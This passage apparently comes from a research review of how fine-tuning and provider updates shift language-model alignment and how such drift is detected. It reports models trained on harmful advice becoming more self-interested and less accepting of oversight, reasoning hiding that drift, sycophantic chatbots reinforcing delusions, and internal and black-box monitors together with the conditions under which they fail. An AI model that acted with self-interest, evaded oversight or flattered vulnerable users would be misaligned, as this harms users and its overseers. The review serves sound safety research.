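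The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems. Kaplan would need about 140 stems instead of 30 to reduce Llama's largest minimum detectable drift from 10.8 points to 5. Studies that report very low rates need far more data. To have the same 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

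### What a finding of "no change" means

A test that finds no significant change may have been too weak to detect one, so Kaplan gives each such result an equivalence bound, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90 per cent confidence interval. For Qwen trained at a dose of 75 per cent and tested with reasoning on, the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9 points. At a dose of 25 per cent with reasoning off, it runs from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is 9.2. Neither drift is statistically significant, but only the first result is good evidence that any change was small. The second is compatible with both no change and a fall of 9 points.

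Kaplan uses 5 points as a guide to what counts as small. He had that figure in mind when he planned the experiments, but did not formally set it before measuring. As with the threshold for a behavioural shift, a limit set in advance would be more convincing.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, use a 5-point margin to give three verdicts instead of two: shifted, equivalent to the original, or indeterminate. The third verdict keeps a lack of evidence from counting as evidence of continuity. They trained four open models on mathematics and programming, with no harmful content, and checked 15 kinds of behaviour in each, from refusals to stereotyping. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, 18 of the 60 results had shifted, 32 were equivalent and 10 were indeterminate. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct solutions,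 produced 3 shifts, 47 equivalent results and 10 indeterminate ones.

### The same versions with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's main result comes from testing the same trained versions of Qwen with and without reasoning. The first three rows of the table give self-interest drift in percentage points. The last two rows give the share of answers to new medical questions that the classifier labelled harmful.

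| Harmful share of training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | 0 | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

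With reasoning on, the model seems unaffected until harmful answers make up 90 per cent of its training data, but with reasoning off, its behaviour gets steadily worse as that proportion rises. Both tests use the same weights, so the harmful training had changed the model even at lower proportions, and reasoning kept most of the effect out of its answers. The exact threshold is uncertain because most proportions had only one training run.

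A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the drift. When Kaplan limited the 75 per cent version to 256 tokens of reasoning, its drift was 4.7 points, compared with 20.9 without reasoning. He also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, either rows of dots or one repeated sentence. The filler seemed to hide some of the drift, but less than real reasoning did, and only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

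He offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. It also moves every version close to a perfect score, which leaves little room for differences between them, although that cannot explain a gap of nearly 30 points. The model does not seem to have reached harmful conclusions in its reasoning and then hidden them in its answers. The classifier found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases for the 75 per cent version. This check was rough because Kaplan had validated the classifier on answers, not on reasoning.

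The way a test handles unfinished reasoning also affects the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75 per cent version showed a detectable drift of about 4 points. Counting unfinished replies needs no judge and shows that a model has changed, though not whether it has become more harmful. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30 per cent of the prompts.

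Passing a test with reasoning on therefore doesn't show that a model would pass with it off. This makes it harder to find the cause of a change in a deployed system, because providers can adjust reasoning without changing the weights. Suppose a provider retrains a model in March and lowers its default reasoning effort in June. The March training might change the model's behaviour in a way that users first notice in June, and an investigator who looked only at June would blame the new setting.

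It is not known how far the result extends to commercial systems. Both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Kaplan changed them with one kind of training at a time, whereas a provider's update may change many things at once. He points to a 2025 experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice and saw misaligned answers even with reasoning turned on. That agrees with his result at a dose of 100 per cent, but they tested no intermediate doses. Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou judged that 44 per cent of the findings they re-tested had largely disappeared in newer models.

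Two AI judges also rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could therefore pass all of them. Among the self-interest stems, responses to those that looked most like a test drifted no less than responses to the others, so test recognition is unlikely to explain his results. The experiments did not include a model that hides a change on purpose.

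### Changes that an overall score hides

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour. Across all seven, the fully harmful version of Qwen scored 2.6 points lower than the reference, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which is compatible with no change. But self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16, though the fall in oversight was only borderline significant. If the seven behaviours count equally, these two falls lower the average by about 5 points, which a run with so wide an interval would often fail to detect.

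Picking the two largest of seven changes exaggerates their size, because they rank highest partly by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new stems for the main experiments, where self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18.

Averages can hide even more when some behaviours improve. In the fine-tuning experiments of Elcock and colleagues, individual results changed by between −26 and +18 points; 28 of the 60 rose and 30 fell. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Some models with similar overall rates of misalignment differed widely in which behaviours had changed. The researchers also left out test questions from the same field as the training data, so that the scores reflected only changes that had spread beyond that field. For example, a model trained to write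 insecure code got no questions about malware.

### Readings from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for changes without judging any replies. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use these to measure character traits. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the calculation. Starting from a plain description of a trait such as flattery, the method collects activations from the model when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other:

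$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

A persona vector $v$ is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a trait. To compare two versions of a model, researchers run the same prompts through both and measure how far the average activation has moved along $v$. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) cautions that such a vector summarises the trait but does not fully describe the mechanism behind it.

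Nghiem and colleagues extend the idea to seven directions, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They find the directions in the original model, keep them fixed, and run 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). A statistical model learns from earlier training runs which patterns of movement along these directions go with harmful behaviour. On datasets it had not seen, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor that used a single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

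These results depend on calibration. A monitor built on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Recalibrating it on the larger model's training runs cut the misses to 16 per cent. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned before the training began, and it gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the danger line. It raised the alarm earlier in four runs and later in the other four.

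Researchers can also compare versions without choosing traits in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) defines model diffing as working out how two models differ by comparing their internal representations. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some correspond to recognisable concepts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used one fixed dictionary throughout a training run. The overlap between the active features and the original set fell smoothly from 100 to about 72 per cent over the run. The dictionary left roughly half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it may have missed some changes.

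A dictionary learned from the old version may also lack features that only the new version has. A crosscoder deals with this by learning one shared dictionary from both models. Standard crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so researchers have developed a variant that reserves part of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders still miss the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

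| Method | What it compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Replies to the same prompts | Permission to send prompts, and a way to switch reasoning off |
| Persona vector | Movement along one trait direction | Activations from both versions |
| Trait-space monitoring | Movement along seven trait directions | Activations, frequent checkpoints, and earlier training runs with known outcomes |
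| Feature comparison | Features active in each version | Activations from both versions, and a dictionary learned from one or both |

For a closed commercial model, usually only the provider can use the last three methods.

### When internal and behavioural readings disagree

Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' published code on his own models. At a dose of 75 per cent, Qwen's internal power-seeking reading had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value at full dose. Its answers had hardly changed with reasoning on, but with reasoning off its self-interest drift had also reached 71 per cent of its full extent. Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, before the model had written anything, so they are of little use for predicting how it will answer after it has reasoned. An outsider who can switch reasoning off can therefore learn much of what the internal readings would show.

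Internal readings can also change without behaviour getting worse. The shift in Qwen's power-seeking reading from training on correct advice alone was about twice the additional shift from harmful answers, yet the version trained on correct advice was no less aligned on self-interest. On some traits, two training runs that differed only in their random starting values could differ by about 20 per cent of the full shift. Without a matched harmless version for comparison, a large shift in the readings is evidence that training has changed the model, but not that it has made the model more harmful.

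Elcock and colleagues found that internal and behavioural changes tracked each other closely across different traits, with correlations of up to 0.95. During fine-tuning, however, some behaviours, such as flattery, got worse and then partly recovered while the activations kept moving away from their original state. A behavioural score that returns to its old value therefore doesn't prove that the model has returned to its old state.

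Some disagreements arise because the behavioural measure is too coarse. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), three models reorganised internally during fine-tuning while their refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed at 2 to 3 per cent, about the level of noise. A finer measure, the difference in next-token probabilities between successive versions of a model, showed that their outputs were changing too.

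## Statistical tests for whether a served model has changed

People who use a commercial model from outside usually have nothing to examine but its answers. They can, however, send the same prompts on two dates and test whether both sets of answers could have come from one unchanged system. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state this as a hypothesis test. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an endpoint gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ when the tester first sampled it, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability now. The null hypothesis is that the two are the same for every prompt in the test:

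$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

The tester measures the difference between the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size.

If the first sample comes from a trusted copy of a model with public weights, the test shows whether a company hosting the model serves it faithfully. Gao and colleagues used it this way in summer 2024 and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights Meta published.

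### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a support bot begins its reply to one complaint with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time, and an update lowers this to 50 per cent. For a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the number of answers needed from each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5\,]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

With 200 answers per period, the test would miss the change nearly half the time.

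Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. An hourly test at the 5 per cent level gives an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. To average one a year, the tester would have to lower the level to 1 in 8,760 and would then need about 1,080 answers per period to keep the same power. Researchers have reduced these problems by getting more information from each request and combining evidence from repeated checks.

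### Comparing whole answers

The example reduces each answer to its first word. A test for any kind of change has to compare whole texts, and there are far too many possible texts to count how often each one appears. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a 50-token answer can take about 10²⁵⁵ forms. Two samples of a few hundred answers may have no text in common.

Gao and colleagues therefore measure how similar the answers are. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity within each sample with the similarity between the samples:

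$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}(\text{old}, \text{old}) + \overline{k}(\text{new}, \text{new}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{old}, \text{new})$$

Here $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. The version that worked best measures similarity as the share of positions at which both answers have the same token. If old answers match each other at 30 per cent of positions, new answers match each other at 34 per cent, and old answers match new ones at 29 per cent, the MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. If the model has not changed, the three averages differ only by chance, and the MMD is close to zero.

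A permutation test then shows whether an MMD of 0.06 is larger than chance would be likely to produce. The tester pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these splits that gave an MMD at least as large as the original 0.06. If that share is below 5 per cent, the tester concludes that the distribution has changed.

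To validate the method, the team altered open models by quantising them (storing the weights as lower-precision numbers) or by adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the word choices). They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected 10 answers per prompt. The median power was 77.4 per cent, and the false-alarm rate was 4 to 7 per cent, depending on the model. But power varied greatly between models. The test detected 8-bit quantisation every time in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, 79 per cent of the time in Llama-3 8B, 8 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B and 6 per cent in Gemma-2 9B, which was the same as the false-alarm rate for Gemma-2 9B.

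In an independent check, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results. Power to detect 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, the rate expected from raising alarms at random. They also warn that two hosts running the same model on different software can show a large MMD, which they count as a false result. It is false if the tester wants to know which weights the host is using, but new serving software that alters the answers is a real change for a user who depends on them.

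The similarity measure compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in how tokens are combined. For example, if the old model writes "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, and the new one writes "red van" and "blue car" half the time each, every word is as common at its position as before. The MMD is therefore zero, although the two versions never write the same phrase.

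*AgentProv* (2026) applies the method to agents' choices rather than full texts. It treats two observations as identical if they come from the same prompt template and the agent chose the same option, such as a particular tool. For a single prompt, the MMD is then the sum of the squared differences in each option's frequency. In the earlier customer-support example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would give an MMD of 0.077, mostly because the agent looks up the order more often.

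Model Equality Testing requires only permission to send prompts. A tester who can also run a trusted copy of the model can use another test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes and credits to Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by the probability the local copy assigns to its tokens. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of ranks at either end suggests a difference. Most of the sampling runs on the tester's own hardware instead of the paid endpoint, but the test is impossible for a closed model.

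### Getting more from a single token

Some endpoints report token probabilities directly, which is faster than estimating them by counting answers. Along with the chosen token, they return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. In the support bot example, the log probability of "Yes" would fall from −0.51 to −0.69, and one request before the update and one after would be enough to detect the change, apart from rounding noise.

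Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turn this into a test. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Because the reported values fluctuate with server load and hardware, they repeat the request, 10 times per period in their experiments, and average the values for each token. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

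$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{new}}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of different tokens returned in either period. If a token is missing from one reply, the method gives it the lowest value in that reply's list, since its true value cannot be higher. A permutation test supplies the p-value.

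The prompt "x" could reveal a change in, say, legal advice because fine-tuning or quantising a model typically alters all its weights, which also affects its responses to prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change. Of 16 prompts tested, the longest, at up to 33 tokens, performed only about one percentage point better than "x".

For validation, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five open models. The alterations range from drastic changes to fine-tuning on a single conversation. The team report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra test and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The confidence intervals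 of the first two overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearer advantage over the algebra test is its lower cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

The gain in sensitivity was largest for detecting deleted weights. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with 1 weight in 1,024 removed, whereas Model Equality Testing reached it only with half removed. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

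This method needs log-probabilities, but only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Live monitoring used a much stricter rule in place of the p-value, which required the statistic to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 commercial endpoints.

When an endpoint returns only text, a well-chosen prompt can make a single output token more informative. Suppose a prompt gives two tokens exactly equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 51.2 per cent, and detecting this change would take about 25,000 answers per period. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50 to 99.3 per cent, and a handful of answers is enough.

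With two further co-authors, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call such prompts border inputs and work out why they are so sensitive. When only two tokens matter, their general formula for the squared signal-to-noise ratio reduces to

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens, $\delta$ is how far the change moves the gap between their scores, and $T$ is the temperature. With a tie, $p$ stays at one half, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero. An ordinary prompt at temperature zero is therefore almost useless for detecting small changes, while a border input is close to ideal.

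The B3IT method finds border inputs by trial and error. It sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first token varies. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples each of the five prompts three times, for a total of 15 one-token requests.

The simplest test raises an alarm if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. This suits larger samples, but three answers are too few. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. Across five such prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76 per cent. Requiring three identical tokens from each of the five prompts would reduce the chance to 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 per cent, but hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year. In the experiments, the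 team instead averaged the difference in token frequencies over the five prompts.

On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. A cheaper variant of Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 but cost $67. The team found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the team could not see the first token it wrote. Border inputs are specific to one model, so the tester has to look for new ones after a change.

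B3IT works partly because the rounding noise described earlier helps tied prompts give different answers at temperature zero. If providers adopt software that removes this noise, ties will always resolve the same way and B3IT's search for such prompts will find nothing. But testing would then be simpler, since any different answer to the same prompt at temperature zero would prove that something had changed.

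### Checking repeatedly without constant false alarms

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025), published at the ICLR machine-learning conference, uses a method called testing by betting to deal with the problem of 1.2 false alarms a day, which cheaper requests do not solve. Unlike the other tests, this one looks for change in one chosen behaviour.

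The auditor first picks a program that scores answers from 0 to 1 on that behaviour, such as how toxic they are. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and the program scores both. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores differ. Before each new batch of prompts, a small neural network that has learned from the earlier batches chooses a function $\phi$, which it expects to be higher for the old scores than for the new ones. Each prompt then multiplies the capital by

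$$\frac{1 + \phi(b_{\text{old}}) - \phi(b_{\text{new}})}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where $b$ is the behaviour score and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor is willing to tolerate.

If the behaviour has not changed by more than $\varepsilon$, no betting strategy can make the capital grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent. This limit covers the entire run, so the auditor can check the capital after every batch and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If each batch raised the capital by 10 per cent, the alarm would come at the 32nd batch.

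The team tested this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected nearly 80 per cent of the mildest changes within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect stronger ones. When the team compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms in less than 5 per cent of runs. With only 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm each, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the experiment is.

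The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is hard to set because it is a distance between two distributions of scores, as measured by the neural network, and has no everyday unit. The team therefore based it on a change they considered harmless. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation and programming, because toxicity had risen in each. For translation, they used the change caused by adding a few examples to the prompt. The test then flagged a switch to a much better translation model in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

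Stability Monitor, the service that flagged Parasail's switch of hardware, combines evidence over time in a related way. Each of its checks takes 800 requests with replies of a few tokens. Leshin and colleagues convert every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then calculate the energy distance between the old replies $X$ and the new replies $Y$:

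$$E = 2\,\overline{\|X - Y\|} - \overline{\|X - X'\|} - \overline{\|Y - Y'\|}$$

The three terms are the average distances between the old and new samples, within the old sample and within the new one. This is the same comparison as the MMD, with distance in place of similarity. The service sums the energy distances for all prompts, obtains a p-value from a permutation test and combines it with the p-values from earlier checks against the same baseline. Once the combined evidence passes a preset threshold, the service records a change and makes the latest sample the new baseline. It uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so unlike B3IT it does not need to find new ones after a change.

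In hourly validation runs, the service detected a new model family, a new model version, different serving software and quantisation at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. This shows that weak evidence can add up to a detection, but the team publish no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many false alarms come with this sensitivity.

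### The methods compared

The error rates in this table come from the papers that introduced each method. They are not directly comparable, because each team tested different models and changes.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Queries per check | Reported error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Changes in which tokens appear where in an answer | Some quantised models; changes in how tokens combine | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | Median power 77.4%; false alarms 4–7% |
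| Behavioural shift audit | A change in one scored behaviour beyond a tolerance | Every behaviour without a score; rare, isolated changes | Hundreds to a few thousand prompts, answered by both versions | Detection of nearly 80% or more; false alarms below 5% |
| Log-probability tracking | Very small changes in weights or serving | Changes that leave the first token alone; endpoints without log-probabilities | 10 one-token requests | AUC 0.915 |
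| B3IT | Very small changes in weights or serving | Endpoints without border inputs or with hidden reasoning | 15 one-token requests, after a search | AUC 0.9 |
| Stability Monitor | Changes in short replies to a fixed set of prompts | Small changes in settings, until evidence builds up | 800 short requests | Four of five changes caught at once, the fifth after 18 checks; no false-alarm rate |

### What an alarm leaves open

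Four of the five tests check for any difference in output but cannot show whether it matters to anyone. When Gao and colleagues compared hosted and altered versions of Llama models on programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in differences in accuracy. A harmless update could cause a large MMD. For example, if an update makes a model start every reply with "Sure!", every later word shifts position and no longer lines up with the old answers, although the content is the same. Log-probability tracking can also detect fine-tuning on a single conversation, a change few users would notice.

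The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that a model has not changed. A one-letter prompt will not reveal a new safety filter that acts only on medical questions, or a router that sends only long conversations to a different model. Faults that affect only some requests are harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the errors at Anthropic in 2025, which affected up to 16 per cent of requests, went undetected for weeks. If a fault hits 16 per cent of requests at random, a 10-point fall among those requests becomes a 1.6-point fall overall, and the support bot example would need nearly 15,000 answers per period instead of 384.

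None of the tests identifies the cause of a change, because new weights, a new system prompt and new chips can all produce the same alarm. The paper proposing log-probability tracking argues that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause, because it can affect users' applications and researchers' results. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but it does not help a customer decide whether to stop using the model.

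The behavioural shift audit comes closer to answering that customer's question. A hospital could test whether its chatbot still sends emergencies to urgent care, and ignore changes in style. But the hospital has to know in advance which behaviours matter and have a reliable way to score them, which remains difficult for deception or made-up facts. The audit would also miss a new fault in any behaviour the hospital had not thought to measure.

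The two approaches can work together. Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking as a first check that triggers closer investigation, and Richter and colleagues suggest using their behavioural audit to decide where a full evaluation is worth the money. A deployer could track an endpoint's log-probabilities every hour for a few cents or dollars a year, run the audit after an alarm, and pay for a full evaluation only if an important behaviour has changed. Because log-probability tracking can miss changes that affect only certain prompts, the deployer would still need to run the audit occasionally when there has been no alarm. The deployer would also need to store answers for the audit in advance, because the old version may no longer be available by the time an alarm sounds.

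## Tracking deployed models over months

In the summer of 2023, some ChatGPT users thought it was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the two models behind it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's API offered a March and a June version of each, so the researchers could send both versions the same questions. Some of GPT-4's results improved and others got worse.

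| Task given to GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Giving an answer to opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions, using search software | 1.2% | 37.8% |

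Zou disagreed with some news reports that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he called it very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied the same month with *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* in AI Snake Oil. They distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Much of the apparent decline came from formatting and the choice of test questions.

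The programming result shows the effect of formatting. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 easy problems by submitting its answers to the automatic judge on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version added the marks that make a chat window display text as code, which made its answers invalid Python. Once the team removed the extra text, the June version solved 35 problems and the March version 26. With so few problems, a difference of nine could be chance, but there is no sign here that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

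Formatting also explains at least part of the rise in GPT-4's score on multi-step questions, from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent. The search software could read only replies in a set format, and in March GPT-4 could find the right answer and still fail because it had ignored that format.

The results on prime numbers depended on which numbers were tested. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers instead, the decline disappeared. Chen and colleagues' later figures cover 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version called nearly every number composite, so it got almost all the composites right but only about 2 per cent of the primes. Its score could therefore range from about 2 to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the proportion of primes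 in the test.

The later figures do not support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the March version was also guessing, and almost always guessed "prime". A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on an even mix of primes and composites, and the March version scored 84. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version wrote out its divisions in answers that averaged 638 characters, while the June version's answers averaged 4. Without that request, the gap in accuracy between the versions shrank from 33 points to 9. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version ignoring an instruction, although the experiment does not show whether a different prompt would have restored the old accuracy.

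In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that capabilities had been lost, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out. They argue that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers never repeat for the largest models, and that later fine-tuning mainly changes behaviour. This argument applies only if the provider has fine-tuned the same pre-trained model. An alias can also move to a separately trained model, which may lack an ability the old one had.

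To tell whether a model has lost an ability or only changed how it answers, a tester can remove the formatting, reword the prompt or ask again for the reasoning. If the score recovers, the ability was still there. A company whose software uses a fixed prompt still has a problem, because code in the wrong format can stop the software from working.

Responses to opinion questions also changed, which had little to do with formatting or ability. GPT-4 answered far fewer of these questions, and in June it would reply that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27 per cent of its answers changed between versions. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice as a check, and answers differed between the two runs in 2.8 per cent of cases for March and 7.0 per cent for June. Randomness therefore explains only a small part of the 27 per cent.

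The study compared two named versions, both of which customers could still request, so Chishti and colleagues are wrong to cite the fall from 52 to 10 per cent as a change "without any version change". The large changes may also reflect the choice of tasks. Chen and colleagues mention ChatLog, an earlier project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most changes on common benchmarks were less than 5 per cent.

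### One alias, two months apart

OpenAI's alias `gpt-5-chat-latest` points to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT currently uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chatbots encourage delusions, and compared the alias's behaviour in mid-August and early October 2025. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was open to conspiracy theories or seemed to be in the early stages of mania, in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A fixed version of GPT-5 then graded the replies for four harmful behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. It rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

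In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

The August conversations came from SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied the prompts and the simulated user, so a difference in how the two sets of tests were run could have contributed to the reversal. But the scores for the older alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` hardly changed between the two sets. A change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected those scores too, so it is more likely that GPT-5 itself, or how OpenAI served it, had changed.

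The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations. They gave helpful behaviour an average score of 5.05 per turn (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6) and harmful behaviour 1.95 (0.7 to 3.2), a ratio of less than three to one. Their scores for individual behaviours correlated only moderately (0.41).

Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is practically worthless if a product can change this much while its name and version stay the same. The alias is meant to follow new versions, so the version behind it may well have changed. The August result also still describes the model people were using in August. To make such results useful for longer, testers need a record of which version produced them.

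The same study shows that API test results may not apply to the chatbot. In October, ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the API, and its harmful behaviour scored 7.4 per turn on the website and 12.7 through the API. OpenAI presents the two as the same or nearly the same model. Long-term tracking mostly uses the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, so it can miss changes that affect only chatbot users, or find changes that don't affect them.

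Other researchers compare successive versions released under different names. Kaplan cites M. Z. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026), which followed changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Such a comparison can show what changes when users upgrade, but not whether a version changed while people were using it. Kaplan adds that neither Naser, Chen and colleagues, nor Kirgis and colleagues report the smallest change their measurements could detect.

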